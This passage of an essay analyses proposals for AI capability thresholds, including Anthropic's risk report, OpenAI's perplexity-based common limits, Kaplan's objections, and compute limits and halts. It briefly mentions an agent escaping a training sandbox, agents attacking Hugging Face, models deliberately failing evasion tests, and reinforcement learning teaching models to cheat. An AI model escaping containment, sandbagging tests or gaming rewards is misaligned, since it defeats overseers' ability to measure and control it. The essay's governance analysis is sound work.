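| 10% | 7 | 15 |
| 3.5% | 9 | 45 |

As the line falls, catching each further dangerous model means stopping more harmless ones. Lowering it from 50% to 20% stops three more dangerous models and five more harmless ones. Lowering it from 10% to 3.5% stops two more dangerous models and 30 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is at least 15 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. Someone who expects a missed dangerous model to kill thousands of people would readily accept that tradeoff. One dangerous model still gets through at 3.5%, because its elicitation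 gap is more than fourteenfold.

These numbers also help explain why companies come under pressure to move a line once a model has crossed it. At 3.5%, five out of six models that cross are harmless. A manager who argues that the latest one is probably fine will usually be right, and can add that the product is delayed and rivals haven't stopped. But the same argument applies to all 54 models that cross, so a company that accepts it every time will release all nine dangerous models it had caught.

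A developer may have good reasons to move a threshold. For example, if testers improved their methods until nobody else could get a model to score more than three times what they had measured, the threshold could rise to about 17%, and far fewer harmless models would cross it. A developer that states in advance what evidence would justify a change will find it easier to resist moving the threshold for bad reasons.

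### Acting without proof of danger

A false alarm does less harm if the response is milder than a halt. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which was similar to the later CB-1. It therefore added filters for a narrow range of dangerous requests and tightened the security of the model's weights, but it still released the model, so a false alarm would have affected its customers fairly little.

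This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer without requiring anyone to calculate a margin. Its weakness is that the developer decides what counts as ruling a danger out. A company with a shallow test may rule out a danger that a more careful company, testing the same model, would not.

### Anthropic's warning line for automated research

Anthropic has another threshold for AI that automates AI research, because such models could improve their successors faster than people can understand or control them. It revised this threshold in its August 2026 risk report. The company also has an early-warning threshold, which should give it time to prepare before the risk becomes severe.

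The blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated by August, so the company had to rely more on how AI was changing its own work. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa writes that Anthropic's private estimate of the resulting speed-up was just under a factor of two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low.

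If a company's estimated speed-up is very close to a limit, the company can't tell whether it has crossed that limit. Suppose the limit is a twofold speed-up and the estimate is METR's figure of 1.97. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.4 (an invented figure), there would be about a 47% chance that the true speed-up was above two. A company that wanted to be 95% confident of staying below the limit would have to act when its estimate reached about 1.34.

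In November, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous.

Changing a threshold in the same report that assesses models against it invites suspicion, even if the new version is better. METR (2026) had given reasons to want a better one in May, when it criticised Anthropic for overlooking speed-ups short of full automation and asked for evidence that would give earlier notice of progress. A company that revises a threshold can remove much of the doubt by reporting whether its models would have crossed the old version.

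### A common limit based on prediction

A company that stops alone may fall behind rivals that continue. OpenAI says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed common limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

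Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They could loosen the limits as safety methods and people's abilities improved, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

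As a shared yardstick, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it eight days earlier. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

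If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two successive tokens, its loss is (0.105 + 0.916) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.51, and its perplexity is about 1.67. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.65, and a loss of 0.4 to about 1.49. Lower values of both mean better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. OpenAI measures loss after pretraining, using internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70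 and 0.68, where perplexity is close to two.

Loss has advantages over a test of dangerous abilities. A developer can calculate it before there is a finished assistant to test, and without first finding the right scaffold. Loss can also signal that new abilities are likely, even if nobody has thought to test for them. But it doesn't reveal what those abilities will be, and Pachocki admits to not knowing. Setting a safe limit would require predicting which abilities will appear at which loss, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had done so.

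Pachocki would keep the first limit in place until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to monitors that read a model's visible reasoning. That milestone needs its own test because perplexity can't measure whether it has been met.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's own index of capability:

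| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable by this index. OpenAI's data supports the same objection over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

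Kaplan also warned that if companies limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is a strong objection to limiting loss alone, because reinforcement learning rewards high scores and can teach models to cheat. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

A limit on loss would slow progress by an uncertain amount. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models that reason before answering, ability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as ability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this applied to the leading companies, a year's progress would take nearly two years under the limit. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly, since companies would behave differently if they could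 improve only the later stages of training.

Models from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. One model's software splits the passage into 2,000 tokens, so its loss is 0.5 per token. The other's splits it into 2,500, so its loss is 0.4. The second model looks better only because its tokens are shorter. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem closer to a limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this was not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would be enough here.

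The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A common text would solve this, but companies might train on it if it were public. An independent body would therefore probably have to keep it secret and run the measurements.

Companies could also manipulate their perplexity scores. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity without much harm to the abilities it cared about, for example by leaving the kinds of code that appear in the test out of the training data. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most other measures unless a company deliberately sabotaged its result. But a binding limit would give companies a reason to sabotage it, whereas until now they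 have wanted the lowest possible loss.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI accelerates AI research. Together they cover far more of the danger than loss does, but they have problems that loss avoids. A model can deliberately fail a test of evasion, and Anthropic has struggled to establish whether AI has doubled the speed of its research.

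### How much time a margin buys

A margin measured in loss gives less time to prepare when loss falls faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published models in OpenAI's figures for METR. From 2022 until about February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training, would suggest a slowdown.

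Suppose that danger begins at a loss of 0.70 and companies agree to stop at 0.72. The margin of 0.02 would have given them about 11 months of warning at the earlier rate, but gives them less than seven weeks at the current one. To keep the 11 months, companies would have to stop at about 0.84, a level at which models had not yet begun to solve open mathematical problems.

The recent rate is based on few models, so it could change considerably with new data. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test uses only a small amount of code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Publishing the same models' losses on several other texts would help settle the matter.

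Even a reliable curve would not guarantee a warning, because abilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic's August report lists this possibility among its limitations. Loss could still fall steadily during such a change, so a company might not discover the danger until it had already trained the model.

### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI progress without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed embedding outside evaluators, coordinating limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreement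 with other countries, including China.

Amodei thought the extra time would be useful because current models are capable enough to study. In 2023, models could hardly deceive or act on their own, so a pause would have given researchers little to work with. Now, even a year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added "speed limits" on AI improving itself to a list of principles for legislation. A speed limit requires a measure of speed that outsiders can check. The closest thing to one so far is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that estimate with Amodei's appeal. To judge whether a pace is safe, regulators would also need to know whether methods for controlling models were improving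 as quickly, and there is no accepted measure of that.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This is a good reason to give someone outside the industry the power to set and enforce limits. Some people inside the industry also want outside help. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that these workers asked Washington to help prepare a slowdown plan. Pachocki has also written that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

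### Halting

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Thiergart worked, argues for a halt because it thinks developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Automated training produces a model's behaviour, so engineers can't debug it as they would software written line by line. The institute considers this process highly prone to producing agents with the wrong aims. It adds that people who aren't worried about misalignment may support a halt for other reasons.

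A halt would stop development before anyone had to know the exact score at which models become dangerous. It would require a way to detect forbidden training. Governments might, for instance, ban training runs that use more than 10^27 computing operations. If a smaller model learned from a larger one's answers, its total would have to include the operations used to train the larger model, or developers could easily evade the limit. Inspectors would also need unforgeable records of chip use, which auditors still lack.

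Limits on computing also become less effective as training methods improve. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run of 10^27 operations would produce a model that once required 8 × 10^27. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considered perplexity a better basis for limits than computing alone. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing, because a limit on models' abilities would let companies keep accumulating better methods that they, or someone who stole them, could suddenly use later.

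Ending a halt would also require evidence that it was safe to resume development. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence of this kind. If that is right, a halt until developers can prove safety might last a very long time. Supporters of a halt may accept that, but opponents consider it a major drawback.

### Waiting for better measures

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A limit that delayed a cure by two years would do similar harm to other families, though nobody could identify the people who would have lived. Amodei also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

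The same worry about lost benefits could lead someone to reject even a moderate limit based on perplexity. A company might give up a valuable medical model because of a metric on which GPT-4.5 ranks above o3. To show that the limit does more harm than good, a critic would need to estimate how many of the models it stopped would have been harmless and how much people would lose by waiting for them.

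Cotra thinks formal standards are premature for a different reason: companies haven't yet published enough evidence about risks and safeguards to base them on. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, and Cotra thinks that in the meantime they should keep slowing down where necessary and could do more. Lasting safety would then require common technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders.

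People who would rather wait for better measures before slowing down also have to rely on tests to reveal a dangerous ability, or some sign that it is coming, while there is still time to act. If loss keeps falling as quickly as it has since February, they could have only weeks.
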